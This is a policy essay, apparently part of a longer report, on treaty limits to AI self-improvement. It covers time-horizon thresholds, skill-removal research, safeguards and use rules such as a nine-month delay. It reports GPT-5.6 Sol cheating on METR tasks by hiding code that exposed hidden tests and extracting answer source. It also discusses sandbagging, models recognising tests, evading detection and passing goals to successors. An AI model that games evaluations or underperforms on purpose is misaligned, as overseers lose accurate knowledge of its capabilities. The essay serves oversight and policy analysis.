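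The post's final objection is that OpenAI certifies itself, since self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had assessed. That has partly changed, because METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and judged it below the Critical threshold. However, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned the public not to treat the arrangement as robust oversight.

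The post instead suggests a halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months (about 350 working hours), roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading conference. This is much easier to test than OpenAI's wording, but METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that whether a model has passed a threshold in hours can be disputed too.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a 50-hour line

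METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on its usual software tasks, and the model cheated. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

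The estimate then depended on how METR counted those attempts. Suppose a treaty forbids any model with a 50% time horizon above 50 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Against a 50-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Legal |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Illegal, but the interval covers both verdicts |
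| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Illegal |

METR considers none of these figures robust. A confidence interval doesn't help much, because it accounts for chance in the results but not for the choice of scoring rule, which changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24. Under the standard scoring, the whole interval is below 50 hours.

The treaty could specify in advance METR's standard scoring, which counts detected cheating as failure. That would settle whether a model is legal but not whether it can do the tasks, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. A company that wants its model to be legal would also benefit if the model were caught cheating on the longest tasks, since that would lower its score. Counting cheating as success would overstate the model's ability by treating the exploitation of a bug in the test as a research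 skill. If examiners discard the attempts, they lose data from several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

With the cheating left out, an inspector can't show that the model is over 50 hours, because the interval starts at 13, and the company can't show that it is under, because the interval ends far above 50. The model is therefore legal if the inspector has the burden of proof and illegal if the company does. The safer rule would treat a model with a high rate of cheating as untested, and forbid its use until examiners have repaired the tasks and run them again. Companies would object that the rule penalizes them for the examiners' bugs. But they have some control over how much their models cheat, and the rule would at least give them a reason to reduce it.

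METR still concluded, from other evidence, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. This is a sensible expert judgement, but it is partly based on the company's own numbers, and a rival government might refuse to accept it.

Another problem with a 50-hour line is that METR's longest tasks take a person about a day, so any estimate of 50 hours is an extrapolation, even for a model that never cheats.

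### Research without an answer key

A model could also do well on coding tasks and still be bad at research. The experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio cites was designed to test for this. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues describe it in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They call the method a shadow evaluation, because an agent shadows a study that people have already done. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model access to work on the questions from two unpublished papers, whose results they could not have seen in training or found online.

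The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The research team then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own automated reviews included many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

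Two papers is a tiny sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team acknowledges it is known for scepticism about self-improving AI, and recruited collaborators who disagreed. Those collaborators still differ over whether the agents lacked creativity or instead got stuck on early conclusions and couldn't use feedback.

If the result holds up, a limit based on benchmark scores would forbid some models that can't carry out a research project on their own. Whether that is a mistake depends on the aim of the limit. Kirgis and colleagues expect fast progress on work with a clear measure of success, such as making AI systems more efficient, which is the kind of work benchmarks test. Most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from AI assisting people, who could supply the judgement that the agents lacked. A benchmark of engineering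 tasks is a fairly good fit for slowing that kind of acceleration, but it would trigger the limit too early if the aim is to prevent research with no people in it.

Shadow evaluations would make a poor treaty threshold by themselves. Each one uses up an unpublished study, takes days of computing and weeks of expert time, and relies on human opinion for its result. It's hard to imagine China accepting an American professor's verdict that a Chinese model's paper deserved acceptance, or the reverse. Shadow evaluations would be more useful as a second check on models that benchmarks have already flagged.

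### Why a failed test proves little

A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do it. If it fails, the task may be beyond it, but it may also have had bad instructions or weak tools, or deliberately underperformed. Scher, citing work by Barnett and Thiergart, states that putting an upper bound on an AI's capabilities is not currently feasible. This is a serious problem for a capability limit, because certifying a model as legal amounts to claiming such a bound.

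Part of the difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 could already make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, and OpenAI later developed that ability deliberately to create its reasoning models. An examiner who tested GPT-4 on its release in 2023 could not have known how much later methods would get out of models with similar perplexity. Better tools can also get more out of a model without changing it. The agents in the shadow evaluations, for example, might have used their whole budget if the software around them had managed it better. A certificate could therefore be wrong within months of being issued.

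Models may also recognise that they are being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and Scher notes that the field lacks methods that stay reliable as models become more aware of tests. A model might then underperform, either because of a tendency it picked up in training or because its developer trained it to fail certain tests. OpenAI's framework calls this sandbagging and lists two responses: finding a way of testing that overcomes it, or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities.

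The usual way to expose a skill that a model is hiding is to fine-tune the model during the test, which means training it further on similar tasks with good solutions. If the model already has the skill, a little training that rewards success should bring it out. This should work well for engineering tasks that a program can mark. It is weaker for open-ended research, where examiners have few good solutions to train on and no quick way to mark the model's attempts. The treaty would also have to specify how much training is fair, because enough training would teach the model something new.

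Examiners can also look for the cause of underperformance. If a developer trained a model to fail, the training code, data or reward records should contain traces of it, and Scher already proposes that inspectors review training code and data for other violations. Such a review depends on complete records, though, and would not detect a model that had learned to underperform without anyone intending it. Examiners could also compare results across related skills, since a model that writes excellent software but can't repair a simple training script deserves a closer look.

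Forethought's note suggests testing models on tasks so basic that any model able to speed up research threefold could do them. Examiners then wouldn't need to measure research ability accurately. If a model can't do five of ten simple research tasks unaided, for example, it is probably safe. This was a good idea for the models of early 2025. As models begin to pass the basic tasks, examiners need harder ones, and it becomes less certain that failing them rules out a dangerous speed-up.

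The remaining option is OpenAI's second response, a margin for error. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of 24 or more, and a margin that large would lower a 50-hour limit to about two hours. Transformer puts Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, at roughly 11 hours, so a two-hour limit would ban models that companies have already released. A smaller margin would be easier to negotiate, but it would require better tests than METR had in June.

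Good behaviour in the tests wouldn't be conclusive either. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't check for this through pre-release tests alone, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

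## Whether research ability can be separated from general coding and reasoning

The entanglement argument holds that even a perfect test of research ability would catch the same models that banks, hospitals and software firms want to use. It assumes that AI research consists largely of coding, mathematics and judgement, that these abilities improve together as models improve, and that developers can't remove research skill from a model and leave the rest. If so, any capability limit low enough to stop AI research would also block general abilities that almost everyone wants, and the economic loss from a ban would be large.

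### What AI research consists of

The first premise is mostly right, at least about engineering. The agent that sped up the training routine overnight had to read unfamiliar code, find the slow steps, write replacements and test them. It would do the same to speed up a bank's payment software. AI research differs in the specialist knowledge it requires, such as how to split a training run across thousands of chips. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure for distributed training, and designing AI chips as examples of work specific to frontier models.

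Much of that knowledge is in public papers and open code. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that users can restore removed knowledge through fine-tuning or supply it while the model is running. A model that is already a good programmer could read up on distributed training much as a new employee would. Specialist knowledge is therefore probably both the easiest part of research ability to remove and the easiest to restore.

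### How closely the abilities move together

Epoch AI has compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, although Epoch's notes on its method give these two figures the other way round. The categories are maths, coding, reasoning and "other". There is no category for AI research, so the figures are only indirect evidence about it.

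The correlations between benchmarks also overstate how closely the abilities are linked. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test because newer models are better at most things. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI notes that, despite the high correlations, current models differ on time horizons and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems.

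The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further and places every model and every benchmark on one scale. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, resembles the way exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark scores and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Equally difficult benchmarks can have different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising capability from 140 to 150 increases the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

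The index combines 41 benchmarks, so it can track general progress long after any one of them has saturated. It can't show whether coding could improve without maths, because the formula gives each model a single score. A model that is very good at coding and poor at maths gets a middling score, and the formula treats the difference between the two abilities as noise. Two models with the same score could therefore differ a lot in research ability. Epoch publishes separate indices for software engineering and maths, which would help a little.

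Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for more than one dimension in benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation. The first component covers about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight, as a general ability would. The second is weaker and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at long tasks with tools but relatively bad at vision and advanced maths. The five highest are all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the models look more alike than they are.

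Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines every score, so improving it raises them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the difference is crucial for a treaty. In the contingent world, abilities rise together only because companies choose to invest in all of them, and a rule could stop the investment in research skill.

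Epoch treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. It considers the companies' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though skills learned from that data might still carry over to other tasks. Academic studies also disagree. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two from 2023, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three separate factors in language models' scores and one by Ilic that found a single general factor.

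The second premise is therefore true of the models companies have built so far, but possibly not of the models they could build. Even the contingent view offers limited help to a capability limit, which needs a gap between skill at speeding up a training routine and skill at speeding up payment software. A gap between coding and advanced maths doesn't imply that this gap exists.

### Removing a skill from a model

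Most experiments on removing skills use medicine or biology, so they are only analogies for AI research. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. Rathi and Radford tried to build language models that lack medical knowledge but keep their knowledge of biology. They trained a classifier to spot medical words and phrases, and stopped the models from learning those tokens during pretraining. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size. Filtering out whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training on medical text with about a thirtieth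 of the compute.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered one. They compared filtering with unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a skill that a model already has. At the largest size, the model with the strictest token filter needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model, but the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Filtering therefore increases the training needed to recover a skill but doesn't prevent recovery.

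Medical knowledge is also fairly easy to filter out, because most medical text is recognisably medical. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some data builds a skill without containing any obvious knowledge of it. GPT-2's training set was English with occasional scraps of French, and users could still get basic French out of the model. A developer could filter out every AI paper and all code for training models, and the model could still learn to debug and optimise from ordinary software. Filtering out that software too would remove the programming ability that customers want.

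*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of code. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to a model and trains it so that what it learns from each kind of specialist data is stored mainly in a separate module. Deleting a module removes most of that knowledge. In a model with 800 million parameters, the researchers isolated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module deleted, the model did about as badly on that subject as one that had never seen the data, while its general performance stayed close to normal. Tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The removal withstood fine-tuning on about half a million tokens much better than unlearning did, but Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with substantially more data or compute could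 partly recover the deleted knowledge.

Lisp stood in for a niche or private codebase, and code in the mainstream languages stayed in the main part of the model. The experiment suggests that a developer could remove knowledge of one company's training software, but it doesn't show that anyone could remove the skill of improving such software. With GRAM, the developer also keeps the complete model, which a capability limit would forbid. Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on GRAM, calls ordinary filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. That is a drawback for a company with many kinds of customer, but it would suit a treaty that limits capability.

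*Reveal and Release* (2025) reports an attempt to make a model unlearn coding. The model's success rate on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, fell to zero, but it could still solve the school-level maths problems in GSM8K. This suggests that coding and maths are not completely entangled, even though earlier research had found that they use overlapping neurons. But the method preserved maths ability by training the model on GSM8K problems during the unlearning, so the result may not extend to harder mathematics. The method also removed coding as a whole, whereas a treaty would need a method that removes only research engineering.

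Unlearning probably gets harder as the unwanted skill shares more structure with the wanted ones. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests this on six small models trained on Wikipedia, in which biology is separated from other knowledge to different degrees. In the models where biology was more mixed with other knowledge, unlearning did more damage to the knowledge they were supposed to keep. Research engineering almost certainly overlaps more with ordinary software engineering than biology does with the rest of an encyclopedia.

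Another method, *UNBIND* (2026), cuts a code model's reproduction of chosen code by 97–99% and largely preserves its general coding ability. This helps stop a model from reciting private code, but the model may still be able to write an equivalent program. UNBIND adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs and doesn't change the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with the weights can run the model without UNBIND.

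Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests without removing the underlying skill. Roland and colleagues group it with output filters and classifiers as safeguards that attackers can get around by adversarial prompting or fine-tuning. Scher lists filtering, unlearning and refusal training as possible ways to prepare models for an approved list, but considers all of them significantly lacking in robustness.

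### Anthropic's limit on AI research requests

The closest thing to a real attempt at separating the two came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safeguard against helping other developers build frontier models. The safeguard blocked certain requests but did not remove the skill from the model. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners.

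At first the safeguard was hidden from users. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post, preserves the original wording. Anthropic planned to make the model less effective by altering prompts, steering its internal activity or fine-tuning a small part of it. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers objected that they would never know whether a poor answer was deliberate, and that some accused the company of "secret sabotage". The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The restriction stayed but would now be visible to users. Under the revised system card, flagged requests go to a weaker Opus model.

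The forum post argues that the border between frontier development and other AI research, including safety research, is extremely blurry. One commenter reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the maths in a published machine-learning preprint. Another wrote that the visible version produced many more false alarms. Anthropic had aimed at a narrow target and could inspect each request in context, whereas a developer who wants to remove research skill from a model's weights has to draw the same border before seeing any requests.

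None of these experiments tried to remove AI research skill from a capable model while keeping its general coding ability, and most used models that were tiny by current standards, so they don't show that it is impossible. But the successes involved subjects with recognisable data, while engineering skill is spread across nearly all code.

### Judgement as a separate target

A limit could instead target research judgement, which covers choosing a question, noticing that an approach has failed and changing course. The agents that shadowed two unpublished papers managed the engineering but failed at research judgement. If this gap between engineering and judgement persists, a treaty could allow models that write and run experiments but forbid models that match a good scientist at choosing them.

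Such a line is attractive because people would still limit the pace of research. The essay on those experiments in AI as Normal Technology cites Amdahl's law, which gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process on the speed of the whole. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole process goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If AI does 80% of the work a hundred times as fast and people do the remaining 20% at their old speed, research goes about 4.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only 5 times as fast, or twice as fast if people did half the work. A judgement limit would therefore bound the acceleration without banning coding assistants, but it would not reduce the gains companies already get from engineering help.

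But judgement may be even harder to separate from general usefulness than engineering is. The agents in the shadow evaluations also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. Any business that wants an agent to run a month-long project will want those faults fixed, and the ability to judge when to abandon a failing marketing plan may well carry over to failing experiments.

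A rule about training looks more promising than a threshold on finished models. Drafters could forbid training on open-ended AI research projects, much as they might limit the share of code in training data. In Epoch's contingent world, where skills depend on targeted training, models' judgement about AI research would then lag behind their other abilities. In the deep world, where skills rise with general capability, models would still develop that judgement through practice on other long projects. To tell the two apart, Epoch suggests finding a benchmark of some unusual skill that models haven't trained on and checking whether scores follow general capability. A similar test of research judgement would be worth running before anyone relies on such a rule.

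### Narrow scientific models

Some useful AI has no research ability to remove. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Some biology models work on genomes or proteins, and the training data for some of these already excludes dangerous material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data for Evo 2 excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, while the data for ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins. A capability limit could leave models like these unrestricted, so banning AI systems that can do AI research wouldn't require banning the use of AI in science.

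This is a limited exception to the entanglement argument. A protein model can't replace a coding assistant, and somebody still has to write the software that trains and runs the protein model. Narrowness can also work against the treaty. A system built only to make training code faster could be valuable to an AI company but score badly on everything else, so a limit set on a general index would not cover it.

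### Models already in use

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed the model well below the company's own researchers and engineers in AI research. A capability limit set at the level of a human researcher would therefore leave current models legal and preserve most of the speedup that METR found at Anthropic. If engineering skill is as entangled with general coding and reasoning as it seems, a limit low enough to remove the speedup would also ban general coding models that people already use.

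A developer can at least reverse the decision if the model runs only on its own servers. It can withdraw the model, add a classifier or route some requests elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5's hidden safeguard within days of release.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, don't allow this. The developer can't change or delete the copies on other people's machines, and users can fine-tune away refusals and most unlearning. Filtering the training data offers better protection, but only for models that haven't been trained yet.

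Governments would then have to control the chips. Scher describes hardware that runs only approved models, but this would cover only monitored chips, and smaller models can run on consumer hardware. Scher also doubts that companies could protect their closed models from a well-resourced state. A capability limit can stop better models from appearing, but outside monitored data centres it can't reduce research ability below that of the best open-weight model available when the agreement begins.

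## Restricting what models may be used for inside a company

A use restriction avoids the entanglement problem because the bank can keep its coding agent no matter how good it is at AI research. The hard part is defining AI research clearly enough that an engineer knows whether a given task is allowed.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a broader restriction in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would let existing models keep running but prohibit research that advances frontier AI, even by people working without AI.

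### Bans, rations and human decisions

A full ban forbids any AI assistance in AI research. It would remove most of the speedup that METR found at Anthropic, and even modest tools such as code completion. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for handling AI development, has a similar condition, "No AIs improving AIs". starship006 (2024), a blogger, objects that the plan's conditions are fairly costly and that the measures needed to meet them would probably be unpopular. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, argues against a ban on historical grounds, noting that railways carried the materials for more railways and that AI has helped to build AI for years.

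A ration allows some AI assistance but limits the amount. It could cap the number of research agents, for example at 500 at once. That cap would become less restrictive with every new model, because 500 better agents do more work. A cap on AI's share of the research stays more effective as models improve, because by Amdahl's law the work left to people limits the speedup, however good the agents are.

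The share of research that AI does is hard to measure, since a model that writes half the lines of code hasn't necessarily done half the work. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by AI companies on how much of their research they have automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated. A company would need to report at least how much of its research is automated before anyone could enforce a cap on that share.

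A rule can also require a person to decide at set stages, such as choosing the research question, launching a large run or deploying a new model inside the company. People at OpenAI already set the research priorities, so requiring them to do so would not slow the research down. Approval could also become a formality. If agents submit 400 proposals a day, an engineer who spends eight hours reviewing them has 72 seconds for each.

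### The nine-month rule

The most developed proposal would let a company use a model for AI research only after some minimum number of months, perhaps nine, had passed since the model finished training. A model that finished training on 1 March could serve customers the same day, but it couldn't be used for AI research until 1 December. The proposal appears in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for US regulation that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026.

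To illustrate the delay, suppose a company needs eight months to build its next model with its current agents, which are already old enough to use. It starts on each model as soon as it finishes the previous one. In the first version, each new model doubles the speed of research over the previous model once the company may use it, and in the second, each adds only 10%. The table gives the month in which the company finishes each model, ignoring any shortage of compute.

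| Model | Doubling, no rule | Doubling, nine-month rule | 10% gain, no rule | 10% gain, nine-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 12 | 16 | 15.3 | 16 |
| Third | 14 | 20.5 | 21.9 | 23.4 |
| Fourth | 15 | 24.5 | 27.9 | 30.1 |

Without the rule, the first model starts helping in month 8, and the company finishes the second model in month 12. With the rule, the company can't use the first model until month 17. By then it has already built the second with its old agents. The rule delays the fourth model by nine and a half months if each model doubles the speed of research, but by only about two months if each speeds it up by 10%.

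The AI Futures Project expects the age rule to have a larger effect when models improve quickly, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the newest one and the company loses a lot by having to use it. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have less reason to oppose the rule, because they expect it to change little. The group also modelled the alternative of reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. Compared with that alternative, it projects faster progress under the age rule at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels, where it thinks extra time is most valuable.

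The rule stretches out an acceleration without stopping it. In the doubling example the gaps between models still shrink, from eight months to four.

The group gives two other reasons for the rule. First, it would delay the point at which AI systems can sabotage research or train the next model to share their goals. Sarma and colleagues describe a related security risk, which is that an attacker who compromised a research agent could subtly influence future systems, because these agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. The group's second reason is that companies would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, the reverse of what often happens now. Outsiders would then have months to learn what a model can do before it helped to build the next one.

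If a nine-month rule had been in force in August 2026, Anthropic could have used only models that finished training by November 2025. Judging by the company's figures, most of that year's rise in the share of research that Claude leads probably wouldn't have happened.

A date is also much easier to establish than a capability. The AI Futures Project mentions a cap on research models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index as a more complicated alternative, but this cap would bring back the disputes over testing. The group thinks the United States could adopt a constant cap alone only if it were set fairly high.

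Even a rule based on a date needs careful drafting, because companies keep training models after release to fix faults or add skills. If further training doesn't restart the nine months, a company can keep improving an "old" model indefinitely. If further training does restart them, repairing a security flaw makes a model unusable for research for another nine months. A sensible compromise might exempt repairs that use no more than a fixed amount of training compute.

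The rule also applies the same delay whether the new model is dangerous or harmless, so the AI Futures Project prefers a well-run system in which independent assessors estimate the risk at each company and the government sets a maximum. It concedes that such a system would take longer to prepare and depend on the assessors' judgement, and that it hasn't evaluated limits on AI use in as much depth as its main recommendations.

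Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, suggested another variant in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else still could. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement, but he argues that under this rule the frontier by definition wouldn't advance and power would be less concentrated. His point about power is reasonable, but he is wrong that the frontier wouldn't advance. A competitor could use the top model to build a better one, and the leader could keep working with its second-best model.

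### Routine development and self-improvement

Every use restriction must distinguish AI research from the ordinary work of a software company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines self-improvement as a loop in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and the improved version then makes further improvements.

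By this definition, nobody can classify a task on the day it happens. The agent that sped up a training routine overnight may have started such a loop, depending on whether the company later uses the routine to train a more capable model and then uses that model for research. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the same institute, Jackson asks how to tell routine development from true self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

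It is probably better to regulate an agent's configuration than a single task. An agent that can edit training code, launch runs and install the resulting model without approval could complete the whole loop, even if it is currently used to fix typing errors. The institute expects self-improvement to emerge through many compounding changes to models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, rather than through a single breakthrough. It finds no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

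In a RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues introduce a taxonomy of activity relevant to self-improvement. They distinguish the automation of parts of AI research, which they treat as already under way, from systems contributing to their own improvement. They know of no system that sets its own agenda or designs its successors.

Hyperdimensional similarly distinguishes weak recursion, where a technology is a key input to better versions of itself, from strong recursion, where it plans and develops its successor autonomously. It finds ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI, but almost none of strong recursion. It supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but opposes a ban on using AI as an input to that development.

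That position makes sense if the aim is to keep people in charge, but it would do little to slow research, because people still direct it. The author concedes that weak recursion alone could make capabilities rise faster over the next year or so than ever before and make the most advanced systems considerably riskier. An agreement to slow research would therefore have to restrict some work that these definitions treat as routine.

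### Hard cases

A drafter could classify a task by its purpose (what someone asked for), by its output (what the work changes) or by who benefits. The best test varies from case to case.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in a storage system that both customers and training runs depend on. Fewer runs crash, so research goes a little faster. The task is better judged by its purpose, which was to make the system work as designed, so it counts as maintenance. If the agent had been asked to redesign the system so that training runs could load data twice as fast, that would be AI research. A rule that covered every output that helps training would also cover the software that controls the data centre's cooling.

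A rule based on purpose works badly for synthetic data. A model might write a million sample conversations for a customer-service product in March, and a research team might add them to the next model's training data in September. Nobody had a forbidden purpose in March, so the rule has to apply when the data enters training, and the company has to record which model wrote it. Scher warns that improvements to data are hard to define, and suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data, the subjects it covers or the models that may generate it. Limiting the models fits the age rule well, since AI-generated training data could come only from models old enough to be used for research.

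A company could get around a limit on its own models by buying AI-generated data from someone else. The AI Futures Project raises this problem for its compute proposals, under which a customer might use the company's model to generate data and then send it back to the company. Its best guess at a solution is for companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. A use restriction would need the same two promises. Companies would lose a lot by keeping them, because records of real use are valuable for improving products as well as for research.

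Restrictions on use are harder to apply to chip kernels, small programs that each perform one calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. An agent that cuts a kernel's running time by 20% lets the same chips do 25% more of that calculation. The company may want this only to serve customers more cheaply, but its research agents use the same kernels, and so does much of reinforcement learning, which needs huge numbers of practice answers. This kind of work is already within reach of AI. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* notes that designing algorithms had seemed one of the safer jobs until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

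The most workable test is where the model's output is used. If a model writes a faster kernel, the company could install it on servers that only customers use, but would need permission to use it for training or research agents. Asking who benefits wouldn't settle the matter, because a faster kernel helps both customers and researchers. Maintaining two versions would be a nuisance, and the restriction would still allow engineers to copy the idea by hand.

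An engineer may use a coding assistant without stating a purpose, by opening a file and accepting the assistant's suggestions. When a model is used outside the company, a classifier has only the request to judge by, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that it would make mistakes even if the boundary were clear in principle. For internal use, the company also knows which file the engineer is editing and which systems use that file, so it could allow the assistant in the payment code and block it in the training code.

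The age rule is simpler. Everyone gets an assistant that is at least nine months old, and anyone who wants a newer model has to state a purpose. Most engineers would lose little, and the people who inspect logs and code would have far fewer sessions to classify.

Some cases will still be unclear. Scher separates controlled research, which remains legal under monitoring, from banned research, and suggests that companies register controlled projects before starting them. If a company then carried out a forbidden project, either the authority had misclassified it or the company had evaded registration, and evasion is much harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. Registration would suit a kernel project that takes weeks, but not a ten-minute bug fix. The authority would also have to predict the effects of research, which Scher considers inherently difficult.

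### Whether to exempt safety research

Suppose a team asks the company's newest model to build a checker that finds errors in another model's reasoning. Staff could use the checker to catch a model that is hiding something. The company could also use it in training to reward correct reasoning, which would make the next model better at mathematics. The checker is meant for safety but is equally useful for improving capability, so the best test for whether to allow such work is who benefits and how much.

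The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its age rule. Some exemption for testing is almost unavoidable, because examiners can't measure how good a new model is at AI research without letting it do some. If monitoring counted as AI research, a company would have to watch its newest agents with models at least nine months older, which might miss what the agents were doing. Hyperdimensional adds that every frontier company's safety strategy relies on increasingly capable AI to monitor agents, improve security and study how models work. The author thinks progress on safety would be much harder, and perhaps impossible, without AI as a tool.

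The main argument against exempting safety research is that a company could relabel its capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix the two, and a regulator will know less than the company about which is which. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

Exempting safety research also undermines one reason for the rule. If the newest models might try to pass their goals to their successors, they could do the most damage in safety research, because its methods shape how the next model behaves. An exemption would give those models the work that the nine-month delay was meant to keep from them.

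Requiring companies to publish their safety research could discourage them from relabelling capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results, an idea it says was inspired by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The group suggests combining this with the age rule by allowing safety research only on the compute reserved for published work. Auditors would then mostly check that the work was public, without having to decide whether it was really about safety.

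A company won't want to run safety experiments on its best production code if it has to publish that code, and it may learn less about its current models from experiments on older code. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve some redactions, provided that the company still publishes any progress on capability. But publishing an advance in capability spreads it to everyone, so the exemption can speed up the field even when no company profits from it. In its modelling, the group assumes that compute spent on safety research advances capability about a fifth as much as the same amount spent directly on capability. The true figure probably varies a lot between projects.

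Alternatively, the company could keep the research private and have auditors estimate how much its own models would gain from it. This directly addresses the question of who benefits, but it requires the kind of prediction that Scher considers very difficult.

Testing and monitoring have the strongest case for an exemption. Their normal outputs are scores and alerts, which a company can keep out of training. Safety research that changes how models are trained should probably qualify only if the company publishes it and a person reviews any change that a new model proposes to its successor's training.

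## Checking how models are used inside a company

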